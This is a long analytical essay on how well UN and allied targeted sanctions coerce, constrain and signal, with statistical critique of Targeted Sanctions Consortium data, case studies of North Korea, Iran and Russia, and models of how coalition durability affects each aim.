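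The best defense of the scales is that they measure each aim against its own purpose. If the Council only wants to make a war more expensive, a sanction that does so has succeeded, even if it doesn't bring peace. This is a good reason to use the scores to judge a constraining sanction, but a weaker reason to compare the two percentages, because the tasks differ in difficulty. Biersteker and Hudáková make a similar point about their overall success rate, warning that it gives equal weight to coercion and signaling although coercion is inherently harder. A sender who needs to stop an activity, not just raise its cost, would want to know how many of the sixteen scored a 5.

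Other scoring rules classify some episodes differently. Alves dos Reis (2023), in *Essays on Multilateral Sanctions and Conflict Resolution*, a dissertation from the Graduate Institute in Geneva, describes one that Boogaerts and Drieskens used for UN sanctions in the Middle East and North Africa. They multiplied the outcome score by the contribution score and, for constraint, set the line between success and failure at 13. An episode with an outcome of 4 and a contribution of 3 scores 12 and just fails, although the Consortium calls it effective. An episode with an outcome of 3 and a contribution of 5 scores 15 and succeeds, although the Consortium calls it mixed. Alves dos Reis considers the first result illogical and rightly notes that multiplying lets a large contribution make up for a poor outcome.

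### Few episodes from even fewer regimes

Even if every score is correct, luck can greatly affect success rates in small samples. A 95 percent Wilson interval, which suits small samples, gives the range of underlying success rates that fit an observed count reasonably well. In the 2012 data, coercion succeeded in 6 of 47 attempts and constraint in 22 of 53, so the intervals are roughly 6–25 percent and 29–55 percent and don't overlap. In the final data, the intervals do overlap, at 4–21 percent for coercion and 17–40 percent for constraint.

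Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference. In the final data, the interval for the gap itself runs from about 2 to 31 percentage points, so constraint still comes out ahead, but possibly by very little. Because the Consortium covered nearly every UN targeted sanction of the period, these intervals reflect uncertainty about future sanctions, assuming they resemble the earlier ones, rather than about cases it missed.

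The calculation also treats each episode as a separate trial, which is too generous. Episodes of one regime usually share a target, a war and neighbors who either enforce the sanctions or don't. Alves dos Reis lists results for 41 episodes from fourteen regimes, all concerning civil wars, and counts mixed results as successes. By that standard, constraint worked in 16 of the 41. Eleven of those come from Liberia, Angola and Sierra Leone. All four Angolan episodes succeeded and all five Somali ones failed.

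The correlation ρ between episodes of the same regime, calculated from his list, is about 0.34. The usual correction divides the number of episodes by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the typical number of episodes per regime, weighted toward larger regimes. Here m is 3.8, so the divisor is close to 2 and the effective sample is about half the number of episodes. Halving the final samples widens the intervals to roughly 3–28 percent for coercion and 15–45 percent for constraint, and the interval for the gap now includes zero.

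Comparing the two aims within the same episode is better because both then face the same target. Alves dos Reis reports that in January 2022 the project's SanctionsApp listed coercion as effective in 7 episodes and constraint in 18, with only 2 episodes on both lists. That leaves 16 episodes where only constraint was effective and 5 where only coercion was. If the two were equally likely to succeed, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3 percent of the time. However, some of these 21 episodes had only one of the two aims, and episodes of the same regime again count separately. The comparison is therefore decent evidence that constraint succeeds more often, but it doesn't reliably show how much more often.

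### Researchers' judgment and other pressures

Every score depends on a researcher's judgment about what sanctions contributed alongside diplomacy, peacekeepers or armed force. If researchers make the same kinds of errors for both aims, constraint should still rank above coercion. The changes in the counts give this some support. Constraint had 22 successes to coercion's 6 in 2012, 16 to 5 in the 2015 paper and 18 to 7 in SanctionsApp. The ratio fell from about 3.7 to 2.6, but constraint led clearly each time. However, all three counts come from the same project, so their agreement doesn't show whether outside researchers would have reached the same scores.

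The errors may also make constraint look more successful relative to coercion, because the constraint scale leaves more to the coder's judgment and accepts statements about the target's difficulties as evidence. Targets have reason to complain about sanctions even when the sanctions are not hurting them.

On the other hand, it is often easier to trace a constraint to the sanction than it is to trace a concession. A concession may follow from battlefield losses, mediation or a change of leadership, and even the leaders may not know which one decided the matter. A blocked payment has fewer possible causes. Biersteker and Hudáková report that after 2001 al-Qaeda lost almost all ability to move funds across borders through the formal banking system. In Côte d'Ivoire in 2010–11, after Laurent Gbagbo refused to accept that he had lost a presidential election, losing access to the regional central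 bank helped determine how long he could keep paying for his resistance. French forces then helped to overthrow him, but their intervention does not explain why he was already short of cash.

In the list from Alves dos Reis, constraint worked about as often with peacekeepers (13 of 34 episodes) as without them (3 of 7). This is some evidence against the possibility that peacekeepers, who patrol borders and mines, caused many of the apparent successes. But seven episodes are too few to settle the matter, and two of the three successes without peacekeepers come from Libya in 2011, during and after the uprising against Gaddafi. Alves dos Reis suspects that the use of force may explain those two.

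### How the choice of cases affects the comparison

According to Biersteker and Hudáková, the Council sometimes makes no demand because the target is extremely unlikely to give up the forbidden activity. After September 11, 2001, for example, the Council asked nothing specific of al-Qaeda's leaders in its resolutions. Such episodes don't count as failures of coercion, so coercion's success rate would probably be even lower if the Council had made demands in them.

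The choice of aim can't explain most of the gap, because the Council usually pursued both aims in the same episode. It attempted coercion in about 50 of the 63 episodes and constraint in 59, so at least 46 must have had both aims.

A more serious worry is that the Consortium counts insincere demands as attempts at coercion, which lowers coercion's success rate, but excluding them would raise the rate only a little. Biersteker and Hudáková report that coercion was the primary purpose in nearly 60 percent of episodes, or about 37. Even if all five successes came from those episodes, the rate would be 14 percent.

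The database omits targets that gave in to a threat before the Council voted. This omission lowers the measured success rate of coercion more than that of constraint, which seldom works by threat. The 10 percent is therefore the success rate of coercive sanctions that were imposed, and the rate for all coercion, including threats, could be considerably higher.

The mix of cases matters even more. Biersteker and Hudáková break down success rates by the Council's main objective, and the rates differ widely among the five objectives with the most episodes.

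| Main objective | Coercion | Constraint | Signaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending armed conflict | 15% | 20% | 23% |
| Countering terrorism | 14% | 67% | 11% |
| Peacebuilding after a war | 0% | 33% | 44% |
| Supporting democracy | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In armed conflicts, by far the largest group of episodes, coercion and constraint had almost the same success rate, with coercion succeeding in 4 of 27 attempts and constraint in 6 of 30. Nearly all of the overall gap between them comes from the other episodes, where coercion succeeded in 1 of about 23 attempts and constraint in 10 of about 29.

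Conditions favored constraint in some of those other episodes. Terrorist groups need to move money, and banks can refuse to handle it. After a war, the targets are often people who have already lost power. In Liberia, former associates of Charles Taylor stayed on the list because the new Liberian government wanted them there. Keeping a defeated faction poor with the new government's help is much easier than disarming a ruler who still controls an army and a treasury.

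Sanctions failed on all three aims in the seven non-proliferation episodes, where the Council was trying to stop the nuclear programs of Iran and North Korea. Seven episodes from two countries are too few to show that constraint never works against a determined state, but they do show that constraint's average success rate is a poor guide to such cases.

### Denial as a way to coerce

In *Bombing to Win* (1996), a study of air campaigns, the political scientist Robert Pape distinguished two ways of forcing a government to give in. Punishment hurts its people or economy until the government would rather concede than suffer more. Denial destroys its ability to get what it wants by fighting, so that holding out becomes pointless. Pape thought denial worked better. He counted both as coercion because both end in a decision by the target. An arms embargo can therefore start as constraint and end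 as coercion, so the Consortium's categories seem less separate than its percentages suggest.

In the earlier condition for compliance, (p − q) × S > V, punishment raises S, the cost of the sanctions, while denial lowers V, what the target gains by carrying on. The target that doubted the sender's promise to lift the sanctions held out because the left side was 3 and V was 4. If an embargo worsens its prospects in the war enough to lower V to 2, it should give in, even though the sanctions hurt no more than before and it trusts the sender no more.

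In Sierra Leone in 2000, the Council banned diamond exports that paid for the Revolutionary United Front, a rebel army. Biersteker and Hudáková cite a UN expert meeting whose participants thought the sanctions had probably contributed to the rebels' decision to sign an unconditional ceasefire that November. British troops and mediators also played important parts. Biersteker and Hudáková count ten effective episodes in which the Council wanted a ceasefire. In seven of them, the sanctions worked indirectly, because the parties could not keep fighting at the same intensity.

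In the counts from Alves dos Reis, coercion was effective in 2 of the 18 episodes with effective constraint, or 11 percent, which is about its rate in the database as a whole. If weakening a target often made it give in, that rate should have been unusually high. He nevertheless suggests that constraint and signaling may improve the chances of coercion by changing the target's calculations, and points out that five of the seven coercive successes came with success in at least one of the other aims. This fits his idea but supports it only weakly, because signaling succeeded so often that some overlap was likely anyway.

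The episode boundaries could hide a delayed effect. If an embargo weakens a rebel army in one episode and the army signs a peace agreement in the next, the database records constraint first and coercion later. Historians of a single regime can follow such a sequence, and their work would test Pape's mechanism better than these totals do. For now, the totals suggest that the Consortium was right to score the aims separately, and that a sender that weakens a target should not count on its surrender.

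### What failed constraint would look like

A skeptic can object that "constraint" is an excuse officials use after a target has refused every demand. They can say they only wanted to limit its options, and because almost any sanction raises somebody's costs, the claim is hard to refute. It can also justify keeping sanctions in place indefinitely, since a constraining sanction doesn't need a demand that the target could meet to end it. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2023) quotes China's complaint, in a Security Council debate on Sudan, that some members were trying to perpetuate sanctions "by setting benchmarks that are too high to ever be met".

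The Consortium's coders judged constraint ineffective in 56 percent of the episodes where it was an aim, so labeling an aim as constraint did not guarantee a good score. They also identified the aim from the resolution and the design of the measures, which the Council can't rewrite after the fact. An official who claimed years later that the aim was to constrain would have to show that the original measures were suited to that.

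But the scale is lenient enough that a sender should set a stricter test for itself in advance. It has to name the forbidden activity, the input it plans to withhold, and how far it expects the activity to progress without sanctions by a certain date. Each of the following findings would then be evidence that constraint had failed:

- The target gets as much of the input as before, at a price it can easily pay.
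- It gets less, but an acceptable substitute or a stockpile lets the activity continue at the forecast pace.
- Its general budget shrinks, but it protects the forbidden activity and cuts something else.
- The sanctions lead it to build its own supply, and it ends up less dependent on outsiders than it would have been without them.

The third finding is easy to overlook because the target does become poorer. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium lists cutting health care to pay for the military as an example of an unintended consequence. A ruler who does this has suffered a loss, but the sender has not constrained the activity it meant to. The codebook also has entries for stockpiling, import substitution and trade through third countries, so its coders recorded much of the evidence that a stricter test would need.

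The forecast is the weak point of this test, because a sender may make it overly pessimistic so that any result looks good. Publishing the forecast before imposing the sanction would at least let others challenge it. The skeptic is right to suspect a sender who refuses to say what failure would look like.

Public rhetoric can cause the opposite error. *Hard Targets* (Herbert and Bird Ruiz-Benitez de Lugo, 2023), a study of sanctions on organized crime that draws on more than 60 interviews, describes US strategy documents that promise to defeat criminal networks outright. People then judge the sanctions by whether the drug trade has disappeared, so a freeze that costs a trafficker a year's income counts as a failure, even though it may have done everything its designers hoped for.

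### Studies outside the Consortium

Researchers outside the Consortium have assessed constraint and signaling separately, but none of the following studies gives an independent success rate to compare with the Consortium's.

Giumelli has done the most to apply the three aims to the European Union. *The Success of Sanctions* (Giumelli 2013) examined six EU cases, including Belarus, Zimbabwe and Uzbekistan, and argued that judging sanctions only by whether they change behavior misses much of their effect. Case studies can trace how a measure worked, but six chosen cases can't establish how often such measures work. Giumelli, Hoffmann and Książczaková (2021), in *The when, what, where and why of European Union sanctions*, built a database of 48 cases and 85 episodes running to 2019. They recorded the timing, type, location and trigger of each sanction but deliberately did not assess effectiveness.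 Adding outcome and contribution scores to the database would allow the best available test of the Consortium's ranking, because the cases are different and the sender is the EU rather than the UN.

Alves dos Reis instead asked under what conditions constraint and signaling succeed, and left out coercion. He used qualitative comparative analysis, which codes each case for the presence or absence of certain conditions and looks for combinations that always accompany success. In the 41 civil-war episodes, with mixed results again counted as successes, signaling worked in 20 (49 percent) and constraint in 16 (39 percent).

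His clearest result for constraint is that it worked only when the sanctions identified who was supposed to enforce them. It succeeded in 16 of the 27 episodes where they did and in none of the other 14. Most of the successes also had at least two of three further conditions: a ban on the commodity that was the target's main source of money, diplomatic sanctions, and peacekeepers. When signaling succeeded, the Council's five permanent members were almost always unanimous in their support, and nearly all the successes that his model explains came when the Council was signaling fewer than four norms.

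These results are useful but not independent. The dissertation takes its effectiveness scores from the Consortium, so any error in those scores carries over. Biersteker, the Consortium's co-director, also supervised the dissertation. The study by Boogaerts and Drieskens relies on the Consortium's data too. Alves dos Reis tried several sets of conditions before settling on the final ones, and he describes his findings as exploratory.

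Newer work has not filled the gap. A 2024 study of UN arms embargoes by SWP, a foreign policy research institute in Berlin, finds little recent evidence on their effectiveness. It concludes that reforms in the 2000s improved compliance and implementation, but that many of the conflicts under embargo remain deadlocked. The deadlock, which observers often take as proof that the embargoes failed, shows only that they have not ended the wars. Finding out whether the fighters have fewer weapons than they would have without an embargo requires evidence about weapons supplies and prices.

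These objections weaken the ratio more than the ranking. Senders have raised targets' costs and forced small changes of plan more often than they have won most of what they demanded. But the claim that constraint works nearly three times as often as coercion should not guide the design of a new sanction, because the ratio depends on where the Consortium drew its thresholds, and the difference nearly disappears in armed conflicts. The evidence also does not show that stopping an activity by denial is easier than persuading the target to stop it. Settling that would require a count of the cases scored 5 and, ideally, a second team of coders who had not seen the first team's scores.

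## Choosing measures that fit the aim

Once a sender knows what it wants from a sanction, it has to decide whom to name, what to withhold and who will enforce it. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium's data show which of these choices went with success for each aim, but the Consortium stresses that these are only correlations. In 2012 it counted only six effective episodes of coercion, so a feature common to most of them may describe little more than a few West African cases. Some features also reflect the case more than the design of the sanctions. The Security Council may act fast and name its targets at once because no permanent member has a friend to protect, and sanctions would probably do better in such cases whatever their wording.

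### What went with success for each aim

Coercion worked more often when the Council asked for something narrow, such as holding an election or handing over suspects, named its targets immediately and included the ruler's key supporters. A target can recognize and meet a narrow demand, and a businessman who loses access to his foreign accounts has a reason to press a ruler whom the sanctions barely affect. Measures that the Council authorized but never imposed, such as a flight ban on Sudan, were particularly ineffective. Attempts to coerce rebel factions and terrorist groups failed more often than attempts to coerce government leaders. Among governments, Biersteker and van Bergeijk consider monarchies and regimes built around one person more vulnerable than military or single-party regimes, because they have relied more on money from abroad.

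Sanctions constrained their targets more often when they focused on one party, whether a government's leaders, a particular rebel faction or a terrorist group. The Council often imposed embargoes on all sides of a war, but these did worse, as did measures limited to one region of a country. Under the arms embargo on Darfur, in western Sudan, suppliers could still lawfully sell weapons to the government in Khartoum, which then only had to move them within the country. Sanctions also constrained more often when they banned whole sectors or commodities and when institutions monitored them. Every effective episode had a sanctions committee, and more of them than average had a panel of experts and required states to report on what they had done. Failed episodes had fewer frozen assets, detained ships and canceled credits, which suggests that enforcement matters more than the text of a resolution.

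The best evidence on signaling suggests that it works better when the norm is clear. Alves dos Reis lists how many norms the Council was signaling in each of his 41 civil-war episodes. Counting mixed results as successes, as he does, signaling worked in 17 of the 29 episodes with three norms or fewer and in 3 of the 12 with more. Costlier sanctions also seem to signal better, as one would expect if cost makes a signal more credible. Signaling worked in 15 of the 20 episodes with commodity, financial or transport sanctions, but in only 5 of the 21 without them. Unanimous Council votes were associated with effective signals but weren't needed for coercion, perhaps because a ruler weighing his losses cares less than an onlooker does about who voted for the sanctions.

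Speed helped with every aim, and surprise may help as well. Biersteker and van Bergeijk argue that sanctions hurt most when the target doesn't expect them, and recommend planning in advance, keeping deliberations short and using types of restriction the sender hasn't used before. But a sender that wants to coerce gives up the benefit of a warning if it relies on surprise.

### The record of each type of measure

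In written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Eckert (2016), the Consortium's other co-director, gives the share of the 63 episodes in which the Council used each type of measure.

| Measure | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Arms embargo | 89% |
| Travel ban | 69% |
| Asset freeze | 66% |
| Commodity sanctions | 40% |
| Transport sanctions | 23% |
| Ban on goods useful for weapons of mass destruction | 11% |
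| Diplomatic sanctions | 10% |
| Financial-sector restrictions | 6% |

The shares add up to far more than 100 percent because the Council usually combined measures. Eckert adds that effective sanctions are associated with at least three policy instruments, usually closer to four. These instruments include diplomacy, peacekeepers, military force and courts, so the figure doesn't imply that a designer should combine three or four types of sanction.

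Arms embargoes did worst, especially when used alone. The Council imposed only an arms embargo on Yugoslavia in 1991, on Liberia in 1992, on Rwanda during the genocide of 1994 and on Yugoslavia again over Kosovo in 1998. These cases account for five of the episodes on the list from Alves dos Reis, and constraint failed in all five. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation (2022) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that sanctions in civil wars are most likely to succeed when they target military capability, with arms embargoes as the prime example. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because 89 percent of the Consortium's 63 episodes included an arms embargo. Only seven did not, which is too few to tell whether having an embargo is better than not having one. In the same data, embargoes did better when combined with other measures, and the foundation agrees that adding economic measures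 makes them more effective.

Suppose an embargo makes rifles 50 percent more expensive and a diamond ban halves a rebel group's income. The embargo alone would cut the number of rifles the group can buy by a third, the diamond ban alone by half, and the two together by two thirds.

Commodity sanctions have the best reputation of any type. Eckert calls them highly effective, especially for constraint (69 percent) and signaling (76 percent), but doesn't say what these are percentages of. They can't be the shares of commodity sanctions that succeeded, because the Consortium counted too few successes. Commodity sanctions appeared in about 25 episodes, so 69 percent would mean about 17 successes in constraining a target, but there were only 16 in the whole database. For signaling, 76 percent would mean 19 successes, and there were 17.

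Eckert's percentages are almost certainly the share of successes that included a commodity sanction, because the counts match: 11 of the 16 successful constraints is 69 percent, and 13 of the 17 successful signals is 76 percent. The success rates can then be calculated, assuming that every episode with a commodity sanction aimed at constraint.

| | With commodity sanctions | Without |
|---|---|---|
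| Constraint effective | 11 of 25 (44%) | 5 of 34 (15%) |
| Signaling effective | 13 of 25 (52%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |

Expecting a commodity ban to constrain its target seven times in ten is therefore too optimistic, though targets have still been constrained much more often with a ban than without one.

Constraint worked best where the sanctioned commodity was the target's main source of money. Alves dos Reis lists nine such episodes, and constraint worked in eight of them, compared with 8 of the other 32. The eight successes among the nine all come from Liberia, Angola and Sierra Leone, so changes within each country are more informative than the total. In Liberia, constraint failed while the Council relied on an arms embargo and succeeded in every episode after it banned diamond exports in 2001. In Sierra Leone, constraint failed in the two episodes before the diamond ban of July 2000 and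 succeeded afterward, but British troops had landed two months before the ban. In Angola, the rebels already counted as constrained before the diamond ban of 1998. Constraint failed in the ninth episode, in Libya, where the Council had not identified who was supposed to enforce the ban. On balance, the evidence favors targeting the main source of income, but the timing clearly supports this only in Liberia.

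The same point applies to coercion, since a sender can only withhold what it has been supplying. Biersteker and van Bergeijk use an older database, which mostly measures policy changes, to compare sanctions by how much the target had traded with the sender. Where that trade exceeded 10 percent of the target's economy, almost half of the sanctions succeeded, compared with a third overall.

### How targets adapt, and who else pays

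Targets stockpile goods and buy through front companies or third countries. They also repaint or reflag ships, put assets in relatives' names, and move money through informal brokers who settle debts among themselves without bank transfers. Given time, they find other suppliers or make the goods themselves.

The Consortium found more evidence of evasion in effective episodes than in ineffective ones, probably for two reasons. Evasion takes money and effort, so a target bothers with it only when a sanction hurts. Effective episodes were also more likely to have expert panels, whose job was to find evasion. Reports of smuggling are therefore poor evidence that a sanction has failed. A sender needs to know how much gets through and at what price, which is harder to find out than whether anything gets through.

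One remedy is to impose secondary sanctions, which penalize those who help the target. The UN has imposed them on neighboring states only twice, on Liberia for supporting rebels in Sierra Leone and on Eritrea for sending arms to the Somali militia al-Shabaab. Eckert describes them as apparently highly effective, but two cases can't support much confidence. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, recommends that allies coordinate enforcement and approach third countries together. This is slower but doesn't require threatening a country whose cooperation the sanctioning state may need later.

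Like evasion, side effects were more common in effective episodes. Besides corruption and hardship, the Consortium lists stronger authoritarian rule, burdens on neighboring countries and damage to the UN's credibility. The asset freezes on Libya in 2011 covered more than $160 billion, and their effects spread widely. Eckert reports that banks in the United States and Canada froze the accounts of Libyan students, and that telephone companies in neighboring countries came close to bankruptcy. If side effects and success both come from the pressure a measure applies, exemptions can reduce the side effects but probably can't eliminate them.

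### North Korea: technology first, money later

The sanctions on North Korea and Iran had many of the features that went with successful constraint. In each case the Council named one country and specific firms, covered the whole territory, and set up a committee and an expert panel. The Consortium still judged all seven episodes ineffective on every aim. Both campaigns continued after the Consortium's data end in 2013, and their later history gives a better idea of what denial did and didn't achieve.

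North Korea tested its first nuclear device on October 9, 2006. Five days later the UN Security Council banned selling it heavy weapons, luxury goods and anything useful for nuclear or missile work. In 2009 the Council added a panel of experts. For ten years the sanctions mainly withheld technology. The Council didn't seriously target the country's income until 2016 and 2017, when it banned exports of coal, iron ore, seafood and textiles and capped imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year.

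Banned technology began reaching North Korea early. In November 2010, North Korean officials showed visiting American scientists a new uranium enrichment plant with about 2,000 centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that concentrate the uranium used in reactors and bombs. A Chinese company sold the country heavy trucks, supposedly for hauling timber, and the army converted them into missile launchers. North Korea later learned to build its own launchers. In November 2017, eleven years into the ban, it tested a missile that could probably reach the mainland United States.

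The measures against North Korea's income had a much clearer effect. According to Chinese customs data, China's imports from North Korea fell 88 percent in 2018. By then, however, the weapons program had passed the stage at which it most needed foreign goods, and the government found money that customs checks could not stop. In its last report, in March 2024, the expert panel said it was investigating 58 suspected cyberattacks between 2017 and 2023 that had brought in about $3 billion. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 nuclear warheads and enough material for up to 40 more.

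On March 28, 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel, which closed a month later. The sanctions have no end date and remain binding. That October, eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to replace the panel. The team has published detailed reports on North Korea's military dealings with Russia, in May 2025, and on cybercrime, in October 2025. In the second, it estimated that North Korea stole about $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency between January 2024 and September 2025. But the team has no UN mandate, and states outside the group have no duty to answer its questions. China and Russia can also dismiss its findings as those of a rival camp, which was harder when the panel included their own experts.

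The loss of the panel probably matters less than the reason for it: Russia, a permanent member that had voted for all these sanctions, was now openly breaking them. North Korea has sent Russia artillery shells, ballistic missiles and troops for the war in Ukraine. According to the monitoring team, Russia supplied North Korea with air defense equipment and, in 2024, more than a million barrels of refined oil, at least twice the annual cap.

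Sanctions may well have delayed the weapons program by years, though nobody can say how quickly it would have advanced without them. They didn't stop it at any stage the Council had called unacceptable. The Council imposed its strongest measures last because China and Russia would not agree to them earlier.

### Iran: what denial slowed and what the agreement removed

The UN Security Council banned the supply of nuclear and missile technology to Iran in December 2006 and lifted most of its sanctions on January 16, 2016. During those nine years, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) saw the number of installed centrifuges grow from a few hundred to about 19,000.

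Nearly all of these centrifuges were one old, inefficient model. Iran had bought the design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan long before the sanctions, and it could make most of the parts. More advanced centrifuges need high-strength carbon fiber or a special steel that few companies produce, and Iran had installed only about 1,000 of them by 2013. Denial therefore seems to have slowed Iran's progress to better centrifuges but done little to limit how many of the old model it could build. Meanwhile, Iran began producing its own carbon fiber.

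The nuclear agreement of July 2015 did far more. Iran cut its installed centrifuges to about 6,100 and shipped some 11 tons of enriched uranium to Russia. These steps required Iran's consent, so they were a success for coercion as the term is used here. UN sanctions were only partly responsible. American and European restrictions on Iranian oil and banks hurt Iran much more, Iranians had elected a president in 2013 who promised to negotiate, and the United States had stopped insisting that Iran give up enrichment altogether.

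The United States left the agreement in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. Iran began to exceed the agreed limits a year later. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough, by the IAEA's measure, for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. That month Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

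The resolution that endorsed the agreement let any participant restore the earlier UN sanctions after 30 days without risk of a veto. Britain, France and Germany started this process on August 28, 2025, and the sanctions returned on September 27. Russia and China, which had voted for the sanctions in 2010, declared the move void. The restored measures are legally the same as those of 2010, but they no longer have the support of the two countries most likely to supply what they forbid. It will also be hard to attribute any later delay in Iran's program to sanctions, since the bombing came first. IGCC's *Between Power and Promise*, an analysis of US sanctions strategy from a University of California institute, expresses doubt that sanctions will be enough to restrict the program, partly because Iran can't be sure that complying will bring relief.

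### Russia: expensive leaks

On February 24, 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States and its allies began restricting exports of semiconductors, aircraft parts and other advanced goods to Russia. The coalition grew to nearly forty countries. The UN Security Council could not act because Russia has a veto, so no state outside the coalition had to comply. But the American rules also covered many foreign products made with US technology.

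Russia got around the sanctions on ordinary chips immediately. In 2022, researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense institute, and journalists examined 27 Russian weapons and found at least 450 kinds of foreign component, many of them cheap parts also used in household appliances. Distributors in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates resold such parts to Russian buyers. The Kyiv School of Economics calculated that in the first ten months of 2023, Russia's imports of goods that matter on the battlefield were only about 10 percent below their pre-invasion level.

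Russia paid heavily for this. Economists at the Bank of Finland estimated in 2025 that Chinese exporters raised their prices for controlled goods by 87 percent for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, and by 9 percent for others. Late in 2023 the United States threatened to cut off foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry, and for months afterward many Chinese banks delayed or refused Russian payments. The trade partly recovered as firms turned to smaller banks and intermediaries. In October 2025 the European Union was still adding companies that supplied Russia to its export restrictions, including twelve in China and Hong Kong and three in India.

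A coder using the Consortium's scale would give constraint a 3 for higher costs and trade diverted through third countries, or a 4 if generous. A stricter test would measure the forbidden activity itself. By late 2023, American and Ukrainian officials believed that Russia was making more missiles than before the invasion. The Russian government had protected its weapons factories and let other industries go short. Car production fell by about two thirds in 2022, and for a time the country's largest carmaker sold models without airbags or antilock brakes. The government also built a large factory in Tatarstan to produce Iranian-designed attack drones, which contain some of the commercial electronics that the controls were supposed to withhold.

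The controls worked better on advanced processors than on common chips. Russian companies had designed their own processors but relied on TSMC to make them, and TSMC stopped in 2022. Russia's best chip plants use methods that were current in the mid-2000s, and no other foreign manufacturer openly took over the orders. Common chips are harder to control because a trader can buy the few dozen needed for a missile from any of hundreds of distributors and carry them in a suitcase, while a custom processor takes months of work by a manufacturer that knows who its customer is.

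## How long each aim needs a coalition to hold

Coalitions weaken over time. Russia voted for the sanctions on North Korea and later broke them, and traders outside the coalition against Russia resell chips to Russian weapons makers. How much this matters depends on the aim. Coercion depends on how long the target expects the coalition to last, constraint on how many years the restrictions actually work, and signaling mostly on what happens when the sender imposes them. Two simple models illustrate these differences, using invented numbers rather than findings from the sanctions literature.

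### Coercion: the life the target expects

Suppose the forbidden policy is worth b a year to the target and the sanctions cost it c a year while they last. After each year, the coalition collapses for good with probability h. The discount factor d measures the target's patience. If d is 0.95, a dollar next year is worth 95 cents to the target today.

A target that refuses keeps b every year, which is worth b/(1 − d) in total. The chance that the sanctions are still in force after t years is (1 − h)^t, so their expected cost adds up to c/(1 − d(1 − h)). A target that complies loses both the policy and the sanctions, which leaves it with zero. It should therefore give in if the expected cost of the sanctions is greater than the value of the policy, which simplifies to

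c/b > 1 + dh/(1 − d).

With d at 0.95, the condition gives these thresholds:

| Yearly chance of collapse (h) | Expected life of the coalition | Required ratio of cost to value (c/b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | 1 |
| 0.05 | 20 years | 1.95 |
| 0.10 | 10 years | 2.9 |
| 0.20 | 5 years | 4.8 |

If the coalition will never break, sanctions only have to cost the target slightly more than the policy is worth to it. If the target expects the coalition to last five years, they have to cost almost five times as much, because the target expects to keep benefiting from the policy long after the sanctions end. Sanctions that cost twice what the policy is worth succeed only if the target thinks the coalition has less than about a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year.

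The model also gives a value for p, the chance that sanctions stay in force if the target refuses, in the earlier compliance condition (p − q) × S > V. Once future years are discounted, p is 1 divided by the required ratio, or about 0.51 when h is 0.05 and 0.21 when h is 0.20.

In the model, coercion works immediately or not at all, because nothing changes from year to year while the coalition holds, and a target that refuses in the first year has the same reasons to refuse in the tenth. The target's decision depends on how long it expects the coalition to last. If it expects twenty years, it may give in within a few weeks, but if it expects the coalition to collapse soon, it may keep refusing even if the coalition holds for ten years. Real targets do give in late, but usually after something has changed, such as the leadership, the demand or the target's opinion of the coalition.

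The model assumes that the sender always lifts the sanctions after compliance and that the target cannot reverse its compliance. If there is a chance q that the sanctions stay in force despite compliance, the required ratio must be divided by 1 − q. If q is 0.5, the 1.95 in the table becomes 3.9, so doubt about relief can raise the required ratio as much as doubt about the coalition can.

It also assumes that the sanctions hurt as much in later years as in the first. Biersteker and van Bergeijk give two reasons why they hurt less: workers and capital move out of the industries that sanctions have hit, and once growth resumes, people believe the worst is over even if the economy is still smaller than before. If the cost falls by 10 percent a year and h is 0.05, the sanctions have to start at about 3.8 times the value of the policy instead of 1.95 times. Sanctions that start at 4 times that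 value should then succeed, but if the target holds out for a year, by mistake or in the hope of better terms, the ratio falls to 3.6, which is below the threshold, and the target should keep holding out.

A less patient target is easier to coerce in this model, because it cares less about a collapse years from now. With d at 0.8 and h at 0.2, the required ratio is only 1.8. Biersteker and van Bergeijk, however, conclude that leaders who may not survive long in power are harder to coerce. This is probably because complying may itself put such a leader in immediate danger, which the model leaves out.

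Whether a sanction has an expiry date affects how long the target expects it to last. In May 2000 the Security Council imposed a twelve-month arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea, which the Consortium judged ineffective on all three aims. If a target is certain that a one-year sanction will not be renewed, the sanction has to cost it 20 times what the policy is worth in a year. An open-ended sanction is more durable because ending it takes a new resolution, which any permanent member can veto. If the sanction has an expiry date, a permanent member can end it by vetoing the renewal.

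Durable sanctions still need clear conditions for lifting them. In *Statement for the Record*, her testimony to the US Senate, Eckert (2016) warns that automatic extensions make it less clear what the target has to do. In the model, automatic extensions lower h but may raise q.

### Constraint: the years the controls work

A constraining sanction delays the forbidden activity while the target is still trying to carry it out, so it doesn't depend on the target's expectations in the same way. Suppose a target needs five more years at its normal pace to build some capability, and controls cut that pace by 60 percent for four years. In those four years it makes 1.6 years' worth of progress. The remaining work takes 3.4 years once the controls end, so the target reaches its goal after 7.4 years instead of 5. The delay is the size of the cut multiplied by its length, 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 years.

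A coalition that breaks up after four years has therefore still achieved something, even if everyone expected the breakup. Biersteker and van Bergeijk advise against sanctions when the coalition is unstable, partly because failed sanctions make later threats less credible. This is good advice for coercion, but it is too strict for constraint if a couple of years' delay is worth having.

The calculation becomes less favorable if the cut shrinks. Targets find other suppliers, learn to make the goods themselves or come to need less of them, as happens with AI when better algorithms reduce the compute required. If the cut starts at s and fades continuously at a rate g, then T years of controls produce a delay of

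(s/g) × (1 − e^(−gT)).

The table uses an initial cut of 60 percent that fades by 30 percent a year. It assumes that the target doesn't reach its goal while the controls are in force.

| Years of controls | Delay if the cut stays at 60 percent | Delay if the cut fades |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 years | 0.5 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| 4 | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| 8 | 4.8 years | 1.8 years |

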